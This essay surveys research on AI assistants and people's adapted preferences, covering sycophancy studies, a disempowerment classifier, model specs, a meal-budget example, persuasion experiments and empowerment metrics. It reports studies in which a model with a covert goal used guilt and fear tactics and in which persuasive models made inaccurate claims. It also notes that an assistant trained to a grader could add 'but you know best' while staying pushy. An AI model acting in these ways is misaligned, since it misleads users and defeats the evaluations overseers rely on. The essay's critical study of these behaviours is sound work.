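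With the more sycophantic chatbot, the bias towards supporting arguments rose to 59 points and the gap between people shrank less, but it still wasn't significantly wider than with no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann think even the sycophantic answers contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable.

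The results are encouraging for people whose preferences depend on a factual mistake. A chatbot that warmly supports a woman's plan to skip lunch may still mention anaemia, which may be the information she needed.

These results are weaker evidence about people who have adapted their values. None of the tasks asked participants what they deserved from their families, and 59 percent of participants had a college degree, compared with about a third of American adults. Bringing choices closer together also doesn't necessarily improve them. If one woman leans towards asking her husband for money and another leans towards going without, a chatbot that moves both to the middle has helped at most one of them. And if every woman in a village leans the same way, there is no opposite group to compare them with.

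### When people let a chatbot judge for them

Sharma and colleagues used the chatbot Claude to classify 1.5 million of its conversations with people from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

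A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the study mostly measured the risk of disempowerment. It also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user who sent a message the chatbot had written and then said it didn't sound like her. The ratings in the table come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.

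| | Distorted beliefs | Inauthentic value judgements | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the risk | The chatbot confirms false beliefs or doesn't challenge them | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the chatbot |
| Severe risk, share of conversations | 0.076% | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.01% to 0.076% |
| Signs that it had happened | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |
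| Users' ratings when the risk was moderate or severe | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Users' ratings when there were signs that it had happened | Above average | Below average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare. About 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 percent of those about software. These figures are approximate. The classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

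The ratings suggest that people often like these exchanges, at least at first. People who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. This is a problem for developers who train chatbots on ratings. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different answers. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting the answers the model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. Training on preferences may therefore neither correct the problem nor make it much worse.

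Some of these cases are hard to classify as either deference or override. In one common pattern, users asked whether a partner was manipulating them and what they should do, and the chatbot called the partner toxic and told them to leave. The chatbot deferred to the users by doing what they asked, but because they had asked it to judge for them, its view of their relationship replaced theirs.

The study's definition also leaves out most of what makes Jayamma's case troubling. Sharma and colleagues hold that a person can be empowered in any situation, even a prison, if she understands it and acts on her own values. They deliberately treat whether her circumstances suit her values as a separate question. If Jayamma correctly believed that no kiln would hire a woman as a moulder, and sincerely thought this was proper, a chatbot that helped her carry bricks more efficiently would not disempower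 her under this definition. The definition is close to the tests of autonomy that Khader rejects, and it would miss an adapted preference for the same reason. It is still useful for its intended purpose of detecting chatbots that mislead people or take over their decisions.

### Training for well-being instead

One alternative is to train chatbots to do what is good for people. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that companies should offer at least one mode for this purpose. They think ordinary training goes wrong because raters judge a single response or session, while many effects of advice appear weeks later.

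Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone who may not be interested in him. Telling him that the other person is probably busy is kind and may well be true. Hearing this for weeks can keep him from facing the situation. But a rater who sees only one exchange has no reason to mark the answer down.

Anderson and colleagues would score conversations by later results, such as less regret, greater clarity and progress towards the user's goals. Developers could ask volunteers about these results days or weeks afterwards, or train a model to predict them. Users would choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

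The proposal cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots made people less inclined to help others and more dependent on the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues compared these chatbots with ones designed to resist sycophancy. Their results support building less sycophantic chatbots, but don't show that people would be better off with no chatbot.

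An obvious objection is that a company would be imposing its own idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that users choose the mode and can leave it, although they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. This is a good answer to the worry about overriding users' preferences, because a user who asks for a coach has agreed to some criticism. Their comparison with a parent who refuses a child sweets is less reassuring, because adults don't normally have parental authority over each other.

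The proposal works less well for adapted preferences. It suggests measures such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people how satisfied they are. Sen's contented poor man might score high on it. Regret is also a poor measure, because someone who has never imagined a better life has little to regret. A chatbot trained to reduce regret might even learn to avoid conversations like the classes in Senegal, after which many mothers regretted having had their daughters cut.

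Choosing the mode creates a similar difficulty. A woman who thinks her treatment is proper has no reason to ask for a coach. If she does ask, and the coach bases its criticism on her stated goals, it may help her become a more patient wife. This is no objection to the proposal in the case of the man who wants reassurance, because his own goals already give him a reason to stop asking. But when someone's goals have adapted, judging her long-term well-being requires a standard that doesn't depend entirely on how satisfied she is or what she says she wants.

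### What developers' rules ask for

Developers also publish rules for how their chatbots should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) let context alone override as many instructions as possible, to empower users and "avoid being paternalistic". For example, a user could override the guideline against swearing by asking the chatbot to talk like a realistic pirate. The chatbot was supposed to honour users' requests unless they conflicted with the rules of OpenAI or of the companies that build products on its models.

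OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new subsection covers how a chatbot should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend and prefer.

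These values allow a chatbot to do better than simply defer to the user. If it attended to Jayamma's circumstances and strengthened her ability to choose, it might well tell her about the moulding course. But OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of its approach, and explains this as helping people pursue what matters to them. For someone with an adapted preference, that could mean what matters to her now or what would matter to her in better conditions. Remembering more of her past conversations won't resolve the ambiguity, because she may have had all of them under the same bad conditions.

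OpenAI's account of care also includes following relevant social and professional norms, by which it probably means things like confidentiality and ordinary politeness. But the custom that wives eat last is also a social norm, so a chatbot needs a way to tell which norms deserve respect.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. The main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious gap for adapted preferences, which are difficult when faithfulness to what a person says and care for how she lives support different answers.

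Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), published in January, describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* adds that it is the final authority on what Anthropic wants Claude to be, but that Claude may not always live up to it. It covers the main models that the public uses, and Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it. So even a good rule about well-being or paternalism would show only what Anthropic intends. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified came from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show whether it has helped.

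### Judging a life from text

A chatbot built to notice when a user's preferences were keeping her badly off might have only her messages to go on. Of Khader's three errors, it would then be most likely to make that of psychologising the structural, or treating an obstacle in someone's circumstances as if it were in her mind. This is an inference from what such a system can observe, and none of these studies tested it.

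People write more readily about their thoughts and feelings than about their circumstances. A woman might write that she feels guilty whenever she spends money on herself, without mentioning that her husband checks the receipts. She has known about the receipts for years and may not think to mention them. A chatbot told only about the guilt will probably offer advice about self-worth. A visitor to her home might make the same mistake, but might also see the husband go through her shopping.

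An AI system is nearly as likely to miss an imposed trade-off, for the same reason. The chatbot that tells a user to leave her partner may know how he speaks to her but not who pays the rent or who would get the children. Some users do describe such things. Sharma and colleagues found that material and structural problems were fairly common in conversations that showed a moderately or severely vulnerable user, though less common than problems with relationships or mental health. But a user who doesn't mention material or structural problems may still have them.

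It is harder to predict how often a chatbot would confuse difference with deprivation, because that would depend on whose lives it learned in training to treat as normal. If a widow writes that she shares a bedroom with four grandchildren, one chatbot might congratulate her and another might list housing charities, even though she hasn't said whether she likes the arrangement.

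## How an AI assistant could deliberate with a user

If a chatbot can't tell whether the widow likes sharing a bedroom with four grandchildren, it could ask her. Khader's procedure starts similarly, with a practitioner asking for someone's reasons before deciding what, if anything, is wrong.

No AI paper seems to apply Khader's procedure, so the adaptation to conversation below is this reference's own. The closest is probably *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which cites feminist work on how gender and race shape people's preferences about work, care, obedience and speaking up for themselves. It argues that responsibility covers the design of the interactions in which people form preferences, as well as the outcomes. It also lists fields that deliberately reshape preferences, such as public health work on smoking, but Khader would want the people concerned to help choose the aim.

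When the assistant notices that a request might keep the user below the minimum, it still starts helping with it. It then asks why she wants it, corrects factual mistakes, adds options she may not know about, and leaves the decision to her. It helps first because someone who asks for a budget and gets a list of questions instead will probably leave.

### A budget for one meal a day

Suppose a woman asks for a weekly food budget. She has £70 to feed herself, her husband and two children, and she plans to eat once a day so that the others eat enough. If, for simplicity, every meal costs £1 per person, three meals a day for all four cost £84 a week, which is £14 more than she has. By skipping two meals a day, she saves exactly £14.

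The assistant could defer and write the budget as asked. She would get a shopping list in seconds without a lecture, and she may well have thought about this for weeks. But the assistant would be treating the £70 and the 84 meals as fixed, and she wouldn't learn that her children could get free lunches at school if she doesn't already know.

The assistant could override her by refusing to write the budget. She would still have £70 and four people to feed, and she would do the sums herself. Khader's approach does allow an agency to decline to fund something harmful, but the agency can then spend the money on something better. An assistant that refuses to write a budget doesn't free up any money to spend elsewhere.

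Secretly altering the budget is worse. If the assistant understated some prices to make room for a second meal for her, it would be lying to her. The money would run out on Saturday, and she would have good reason to distrust the next budget.

A deliberative assistant would draft the budget and, in the same reply, tell her that her plan works only if she goes seriously hungry, which she may not have realised. How much she eats in total matters more than the number of meals. Some people manage on one large meal a day, but one ordinary portion is only about a third of what she needs. If she doubles the portion, she saves £7 a week instead of £14, and the budget no longer balances.

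The reply would end with one question, such as whether she would eat more often if there were enough money for everybody. It could also offer her two other budgets:

- If both children can get free school lunches, the family has ten fewer meals to pay for. The other 74 would have to cost about 94p each, which cheaper ingredients might achieve.
- If she and her husband each skip one meal a day, they also save £14 between them.

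The second budget isn't obviously better, but her reaction to it may be informative. She might reply that he lifts crates for ten hours a day, or that a man shouldn't go hungry in his own house. The assistant should offer this budget without recommending it, since it doesn't know what would happen if she showed it to him.

### What her answers change

| Her answer | What the assistant does next | What it leaves alone |
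| --- | --- | --- |
| She gets a free lunch at work, so she meant one meal a day at home | Checks that the two meals are enough, then finishes the budget | Her reasons |
| The money runs out | Looks for more money or food with her, starting with whatever she can get soonest | Her values |
| She thinks women need very little food | Corrects the mistake and asks about pregnancy, breastfeeding and medicines | Her wish to put the children first |
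| Her husband gets angry if she takes more | Asks whether she is safe and whether he reads her messages, and looks for help she can use without him | Whether she should confront him |
| A good mother goes without, however much food there is | Asks one question about what being a good mother requires | The value itself |
| She would rather not say | Finishes the budget | Her reasons |

The free lunch is the most important case for the design because the assistant suspected a problem where there was none. Any of these women could have sent the same first message, so the assistant needs to be able to find out that it was wrong and drop the subject.

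If she values self-sacrifice, the assistant might ask who would look after the children if she fainted, which appeals to something she already cares about. If she answers that her own mother managed perfectly well, the assistant has made its point and should move on.

According to *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026), a rational person stops looking for a better option once the best one so far is worth more than she can expect from searching further. The paper assumes a rational user and an AI system that draws correct conclusions from its data. Similarly, the assistant should stop asking questions when no answer the user is likely to give would change its next step. It should also consider the burden on her, because each question takes time and makes the conversation feel more like an interview at a benefits office. Two or three questions are probably enough, and fewer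 if she declines to answer one.

If she keeps her plan, the assistant should write the best version of it, with the most filling and nourishing single meal the money allows. It can mention once that fainting or missed periods are reasons to see a doctor, but it shouldn't repeat the warning with each recipe she asks for. It can also put the information about school lunches at the bottom of the list in case she wants it later.

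If the assistant keeps a memory of past conversations, it should store her reason along with her plan, as in "eats once a day because money is short this month". A note that she "prefers to eat once a day" would affect every menu it wrote for her afterwards, even after the shortage ended.

### Emergencies and harm to others

Some messages call for a different response. If she writes that she takes insulin, has fainted twice this week or hasn't eaten for three days, the assistant should tell her to get medical help before it asks about anything else. This is justified because there is no time to deliberate and almost anyone in her position would want to know. If she seems to have an eating disorder or to want to die, the justification is that she may not be able to decide for herself at present. Neither justification depends on whether her preference is adaptive.

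The case would also be different if she wanted her nine-year-old daughter to eat once a day so that the sons could eat well. Her authority over her own meals doesn't extend to her daughter's, and even Mill's harm principle allows interference to protect the girl. The assistant should refuse to write that budget, but since refusing doesn't feed the girl, it must also help the mother find food.

Pregnancy falls somewhere in between. It makes the facts about nutrition more pressing, but the meals are still the woman's own, so the assistant should leave the decision to her.

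### Questions in place of nudges

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) defends an assistant that works mainly by inquiry. Modern life presents people with more choices than they can handle, so without help from AI they risk losing agency, the ability to act effectively. But if AI systems arrange their choices for them, people risk losing autonomy and living by what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".

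A nudge changes how a choice appears without changing the options, as when an employer enrols everyone in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus argues that nudging would be much harder to control if AI systems used it to help people. If an assistant gives everybody a different nudge, people can't compare their experiences and complain together. A nudge also relies on its designer's beliefs about how the world works, and people who get used to following nudges may be less able to adapt when the world changes.

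Koralus would rather build something like a good philosophy tutor. Such a tutor makes sure the student faces the main questions on a subject but doesn't try to win her over to the tutor's own opinion. The goal is "erotetic equilibrium", in which a person would keep her judgement no matter which appropriate question she took seriously. If a question leads her to change her mind by her own judgement, the new view is hers, even if an AI system asked the question.

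Asking questions doesn't guarantee this. In Koralus's example, someone in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a delivery app, as he would after careful thought. If the app asks whether he has seen today's most popular dishes, he may order one of those for fear of missing out. The question would then have moved him away from what he would choose on reflection. Likewise, an assistant that asked the woman whether she had considered what her plan was doing to her children would be reproaching her.

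There are also questions nobody has to consider. Koralus says someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether there are even lovelier friends at another table. Similarly, the woman can decide about this week's shopping without examining her whole marriage.

Unlike Koralus's standard, Khader's revision condition also considers what the woman would want in better conditions. By Koralus's standard, her plan may already be in equilibrium, because she still has £70 whatever anyone asks her. A tutor who only asked questions could help her understand why she is hungry and leave her just as hungry. Koralus does want people to have surroundings in which their easiest choices are ones they would endorse, such as a carefully stocked fridge, but the woman can't afford to stock hers.

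It is also unclear who would raise uncomfortable questions. Koralus expects communities of truth-seekers to work out which questions matter in each area, and users to choose which communities to join. If everyone the woman trusts thinks mothers should eat last, perhaps nobody will ask why. Khader's minimal standard gives the assistant a reason to ask about food, whichever community the user joins.

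### The person she wants to become

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) considers AI advisers that help people live better by their own standards. Such an adviser would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she aspires to be, and give advice that helps her become more like that person.

People's aspirations change, which leads to what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks an adviser whether to eat meat a generous host has cooked. The adviser reminds him of his vegetarian ideals, and he replies that they aren't his. The adviser's model of him may have been wrong, his values may have changed, or he may still hold them and be making excuses. The adviser will indulge his excuses if it always believes him, but will hold him to values he has outgrown if it never does.

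Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user have to give each other reasons. The adviser has more authority than a flatterer but less than someone who decides for the user. It can't veto a choice, but it can decline to revise its picture of the user until they explain themselves. It may ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated.

This approach falls between deferring to the user and overriding her, and it suits Khader's procedure well in most respects. But Lang's rule about sudden changes can put the burden of proof on the wrong preference when the earlier one was adapted. Suppose the woman told her adviser last year that she wanted to be a mother who sacrifices everything for her family. One evening she writes that she ate a proper dinner and plans to keep doing so, and her only reason is that she was hungry. Because the change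 is sudden, large and barely explained, an adviser following the rule would question her decision to eat properly after accepting months of missed meals.

Lang's account allows a better result, because it supports a person's considered values only by default. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. The woman's dinner could be a similar case, in which she acts better than her principles. The adviser can't tell from her stated values whether it is, but a standard of basic flourishing gives it some guidance. The adviser could ask for her reasons when a choice takes her below that standard, but not when she starts eating enough.

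### What the assistant lacks

An assistant can't visit a food bank before recommending it, as an aid worker can, so it may recommend one that has closed. Villiger warns that new options an AI system identifies may not exist as described. If the woman spends £4 on bus fares to reach a closed food bank, she loses the money for four meals. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the general point that the same recommendation can have much higher stakes for people with fewer reserves and less access to other advice. The assistant should therefore say how sure it is and give her a number to ring before she sets out.

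The assistant also knows only what the user tells it about her situation, which Lang treats as a reason for an adviser to take her testimony seriously. If she hasn't mentioned her husband's temper, the assistant may suggest that she talk to him, and it won't face the consequences if the talk goes badly.

The lack of a peer group is harder to make up for. Mothers in Senegal could stop having their daughters cut because other families stopped too, but a private conversation with an assistant doesn't change what a woman's sisters-in-law think. If forty women in one town each get a budget in private, none of them learns that the others are short of food too. Koralus's complaint about personalised nudges also applies to this kind of personalised help. Lang considers the related objection that personalised advisers would shut people in with their own values, and replies that many advisers would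 send their users out to meet others. That is plausible for a man who wants to be a better father, but less so for a woman who is ashamed of being poor. The assistant could still tell her about a local group.

Finally, the assistant can't change her circumstances much. It can find the right form and help her fill it in, but it can't open a canteen, as a charity could, or raise her husband's wages. This is a serious limitation, because the most likely explanation for her plan is that the family is short of money.

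Unlike the aid worker, the assistant has no loan to withhold, so she has less reason to give the answers she thinks are expected. She may also find it easier to admit to a chatbot than to a neighbour that the cupboard is empty. But she needs to trust that nobody else will read the conversation. Koralus thinks such systems need enough privacy to protect freedom of thought, and for her that includes privacy from anyone who shares her phone.

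### When inquiry turns into persuasion

An assistant designed to inquire may still persuade, and language models are good at persuading. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Those in the main treatment groups discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side. Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

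Giving people facts was the most effective way to persuade them. Models told to concentrate on information moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the models that gave more information also tended to be less accurate. When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at first. They also estimate that almost 30 percent of the claims it produced would be inaccurate.

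This is awkward for a deliberative assistant, because correcting facts seems to be the most innocent thing it does. A hungry, tired woman can't easily tell one sound fact about portions from a dozen doubtful ones about fasting. The assistant should probably give her one or two facts she can check, including those that favour her plan, such as that some people manage on one meal a day. It would lose little persuasiveness by being accurate, since when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive.

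Those models were instructed to persuade people, but a food-budget assistant wouldn't be. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations without that instruction between five models and artificial users, starting from requests for advice or information on Reddit. Of the models' 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4 percent of 372 replies written by people on Reddit.

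The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique, used in 68.9 percent of the models' replies, was a logical appeal, and it is hard to give advice without one. Poungpeth and colleagues also caution that using a technique doesn't make a message persuasive. Invitations to reflect are more useful to track. When the researchers told the models to persuade, only 3.7 percent of replies contained one, a drop of 17.6 percentage points. A developer could watch for a similar drop as a sign that an assistant had stopped inquiring and started arguing.

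An assistant with a hidden aim is more worrying. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, while others read cards with a similar slant. When told not to deceive anyone, the model still used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in 8.8 percent of its replies about public policy. When explicitly told to manipulate, it used them in 30.3 percent.

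An assistant that secretly tried to get women to eat more might make them feel guilty in the same way. It would do better to state its concern openly, once. Some users won't want even that, since Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence people, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. So a user should be able to tell the assistant to stick to the budget.

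The evidence on health is more reassuring. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to choose between two invented food supplements. The model given a covert goal but not told to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's initial preference. Neither version of the model differed significantly from the cards in how often people then gave up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement or agreed to see a health adviser. People may be harder to influence about their own bodies, but few participants probably cared much about an invented supplement.

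Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer who tested a food-budget assistant only on British users would learn little about its effect on women in Kerala.

### Testing a deliberative assistant

A fair test would give every participant a leaflet with the same facts and local sources of help, since researchers shouldn't withhold a food bank's address from hungry people to get a cleaner comparison. Researchers could then randomly assign each woman either to an assistant that writes whatever budget she asks for or to one that deliberates with her. If both groups did equally well, the leaflet would be enough, and the assistant's questions would bother the women without helping them.

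| What to find out | How to measure it | How the result could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did she learn of a usable option? | A month later, ask whether she got help from a source she hadn't known about | She may have heard of it from a friend |
| Did she feel judged? | Have an independent interviewer ask her, and count how many women leave when the questions start | Those who felt most judged may refuse the interview |
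| Did her choice hold? | Ask what she eats after one month and after six | She may stick to her plan only because she is still poor |
| Can a user change the assistant's mind? | Have actors give good reasons for the plan, such as a free lunch at work, and count how often it drops the subject | Actors may explain themselves better than real users |
| Does it influence the right people? | Compare women who lacked money or facts with women who had both and still chose to eat once a day | Researchers may put women in the wrong group |

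The hardest result to interpret is whether her choice lasts. A woman who starts eating three meals a day and keeps it up may have found a better option, or the assistant may just have persuaded her, since persuasion can also last a month. The most informative participants would be those whose circumstances improved during the trial. If a woman's husband got a raise and she still ate once a day, that would be some evidence of a deep preference.

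Follow-up takes time and money, and researchers often skip it. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 people used a web app to work on a goal such as changing a habit. A language model generated the help in four of the five groups. The researchers measured every outcome at the end of the session, so the experiment can't show whether anybody behaved differently the next week.

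Grading transcripts can't replace asking the women, though it would be cheaper. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. The AI grader that Sharma and colleagues used to identify disempowering replies also sometimes classified identical advice differently only because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Training an assistant to satisfy that grader might teach it to add the phrase while remaining just as pushy.

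## Training AI to expand people's options

To avoid grading conversations, developers could train an AI system to widen people's options without trying to learn what they prefer. Such a system would try to leave Jayamma able to do more, and wouldn't infer from her job applications that she wants to carry bricks.

This research usually measures success by "empowerment", a quantity in bits that is much narrower than what Khader means by the word.

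### Measuring options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, who used it to train machines that assist people, define the empowerment of a situation *s* as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s), \qquad I(A; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s)$$

- *A* is the sequence of actions a person takes over the next *T* steps, and *S_T* is the situation she ends up in.
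- *H* is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. If *N* outcomes are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ *N*.
- *I* is mutual information, which here means how much we learn about where she ends up by finding out what she did.
- *p(A | s)* is the probability of each sequence of actions. The formula uses whichever probabilities make *I* largest, so it measures what she could bring about and doesn't predict what she will do.

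Suppose Jayamma can apply for any of four jobs and will get the one she applies for. Her choice determines which of four outcomes happens, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the employers ignored the applications and drew lots, the same four outcomes would be possible, but her empowerment would be zero because nothing she did would affect which one happened. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations a person can reach.

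### From blocked paths to computer code

Du and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person stuck behind heavy blocks on a grid. A robot could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. For comparison, other robots guessed the goal from the person's movements.

When the person was in the centre of the grid, a robot that considered two possible goals succeeded every time if one of them was the real goal, but only 55 percent of the time if neither was. It sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the person then waited beside it, unable to signal the mistake. The robot that raised empowerment succeeded in all 100 trials, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the other robot had the right goal on its list. An approximation of empowerment that takes less computation also helped real people land a simulated spacecraft more often.

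A job service that stops showing Jayamma moulding jobs because she never applies for them makes a similar mistake.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that help programmers. Their method estimates how predictable each stretch of human-written code is, then trains the assistant to write the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold and stop there. The assistant therefore writes the routine code and hands back control when the programmer has a real decision to make.

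In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time and accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often. In tests where another language model simulated the programmer, the method nearly tripled the simulated programmer's success rate on difficult problems, compared with an ordinarily fine-tuned assistant.

The method works for code because programmers are usually happy to delegate the predictable parts. But adaptation can make important choices predictable too. If a woman has written a hundred meal plans in which she eats least, an assistant trained this way would probably fill in her small portion automatically and pause to ask which lentils she wants.

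### Four jobs and four loans

A more basic problem is that empowerment doesn't measure how good the options are. Suppose Jayamma can carry bricks, work on a farm, become a domestic servant or live off her relatives, and each would leave her below the minimum in some area of life. She can reach four outcomes, so her score is 2 bits.

A moneylender now offers her four loans, each of which would ruin her in a different way. She can reach eight outcomes, so her score rises to log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

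Suppose instead that the moneylender stays away and the farm work disappears, but the kiln starts hiring women as moulders, with decent pay and a safe place for their children. Jayamma now has an option that secures every basic good, but she still has four outcomes, so her score is still 2 bits. A system that maximised her empowerment would bring in the moneylender instead of persuading the kiln owner to hire women.

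Looking further ahead doesn't fix this by itself. Taking a loan could ruin Jayamma and leave her with fewer options, but she can always refuse, so offering the loans never reduces what she could reach from where she is now. The offer lowers the score only if the system also predicts that she will take a loan and counts the options she would have afterwards.

### Why it is hard to avoid counting

Economists reached a similar result without thinking about machines. Pattanaik and Xu (2016), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, which first appeared in 1990, start from three plausible axioms for comparing the freedom that different sets of options give:

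- A person with only one option has no freedom of choice, so all sets with one option tie.
- Having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Together, the three axioms imply that a larger set of options always gives more freedom and that sets of the same size give equal freedom. By the first axiom, a woman who can only carry bricks is as free as a woman who can only run a hospital. If both can now also do farm work, they are still equally free, by the third axiom. Repeating such steps shows that any two sets of the same size give equal freedom, and the second axiom ranks larger sets above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu regarded this as something like an impossibility result, a sign that the axioms leave out something important.

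Sen objects that freedom also depends on the value of the options. Choosing between three kinds of destitution doesn't make someone as free as choosing between three good careers. This counts against the first axiom, since being able only to run a hospital seems better, even as a matter of freedom, than being able only to carry bricks. But Sen thinks the options besides the best one matter too. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), he criticises standard economics for implying that a shopper would be no worse off if everything except the thing she buys became unavailable.

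Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, finds "profound arbitrariness" in measuring freedom by counting options and describes an alternative that considers several preferences a person might turn out to have. One set of options gives at least as much freedom as another if, under each of those preferences, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option.

This alternative gives sensible answers about Jayamma if somebody chooses the preferences well. If we consider only her present preference for carrying bricks, a moulding job adds nothing. If we also consider what she might want after meeting women who mould bricks, the job adds something and the ruinous loans still don't. But if we include every logically possible preference, some will favour the loans, and Foster shows that one natural way of completing the ranking then amounts to counting options again.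 So a designer who refuses to judge which preferences are reasonable ends up counting a ruinous loan the same as a decent job.

### Counting goals instead of situations

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, improve on empowerment by measuring how well people could achieve a wide range of possible goals. In simplified form, a person's power is

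$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}$$

where *V(g)* is the probability that she would achieve goal *g* if she pursued it, and ζ, usually 2, rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂(1² + 1²), or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four different possible results gives log₂(4 × ½²), or 0 bits.

The measure allows for people's mistakes, so a robot that maximises it wouldn't offer them endless options. If ζ is 2 and the person chooses fairly consistently (β = 3 in the formula for Boltzmann rationality), the best menu has about 19 options. In a small simulation, a robot that didn't know the person's goal learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way so the person could get through. It did this in all five training runs.

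*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far empowerment can differ from a person's ability to achieve her goals. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One interface blocks every goal but lets her flip one of seven useless switches, or none, at each step. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Another interface lets her achieve any of the goals but gives only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A system that maximised empowerment would choose the interface with the useless switches. In randomly generated environments without such traps, empowerment and a measure based on achieving goals usually ranked situations similarly but often ranked different ones first.

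Heitzig and Potham's robot would also handle the moneylender case better than a simple count of options does. It takes into account the power people will have later, so it would provide the means of self-harm only if it predicted that the person would probably not use them. It would also value a decent job for the health and savings that make other goals possible.

But the measure still doesn't recognise that some goals matter more than others. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) make this an axiom, called neutrality, under which a person's power depends only on how achievable her goals are, whatever they are. If Jayamma reliably refused the loans, being able to take them would still add to her power. Heitzig and Potham avoid a list of fundamental capabilities because such a list is hard to compile and a machine would need a deep understanding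 of human life to apply it. That is true, but somebody still has to choose the possible goals.

They suggest that a system could gradually learn which goals people really have and give those more weight. This would make the system more useful to most people, but for Jayamma it could bring back the problem of learning from adapted choices.

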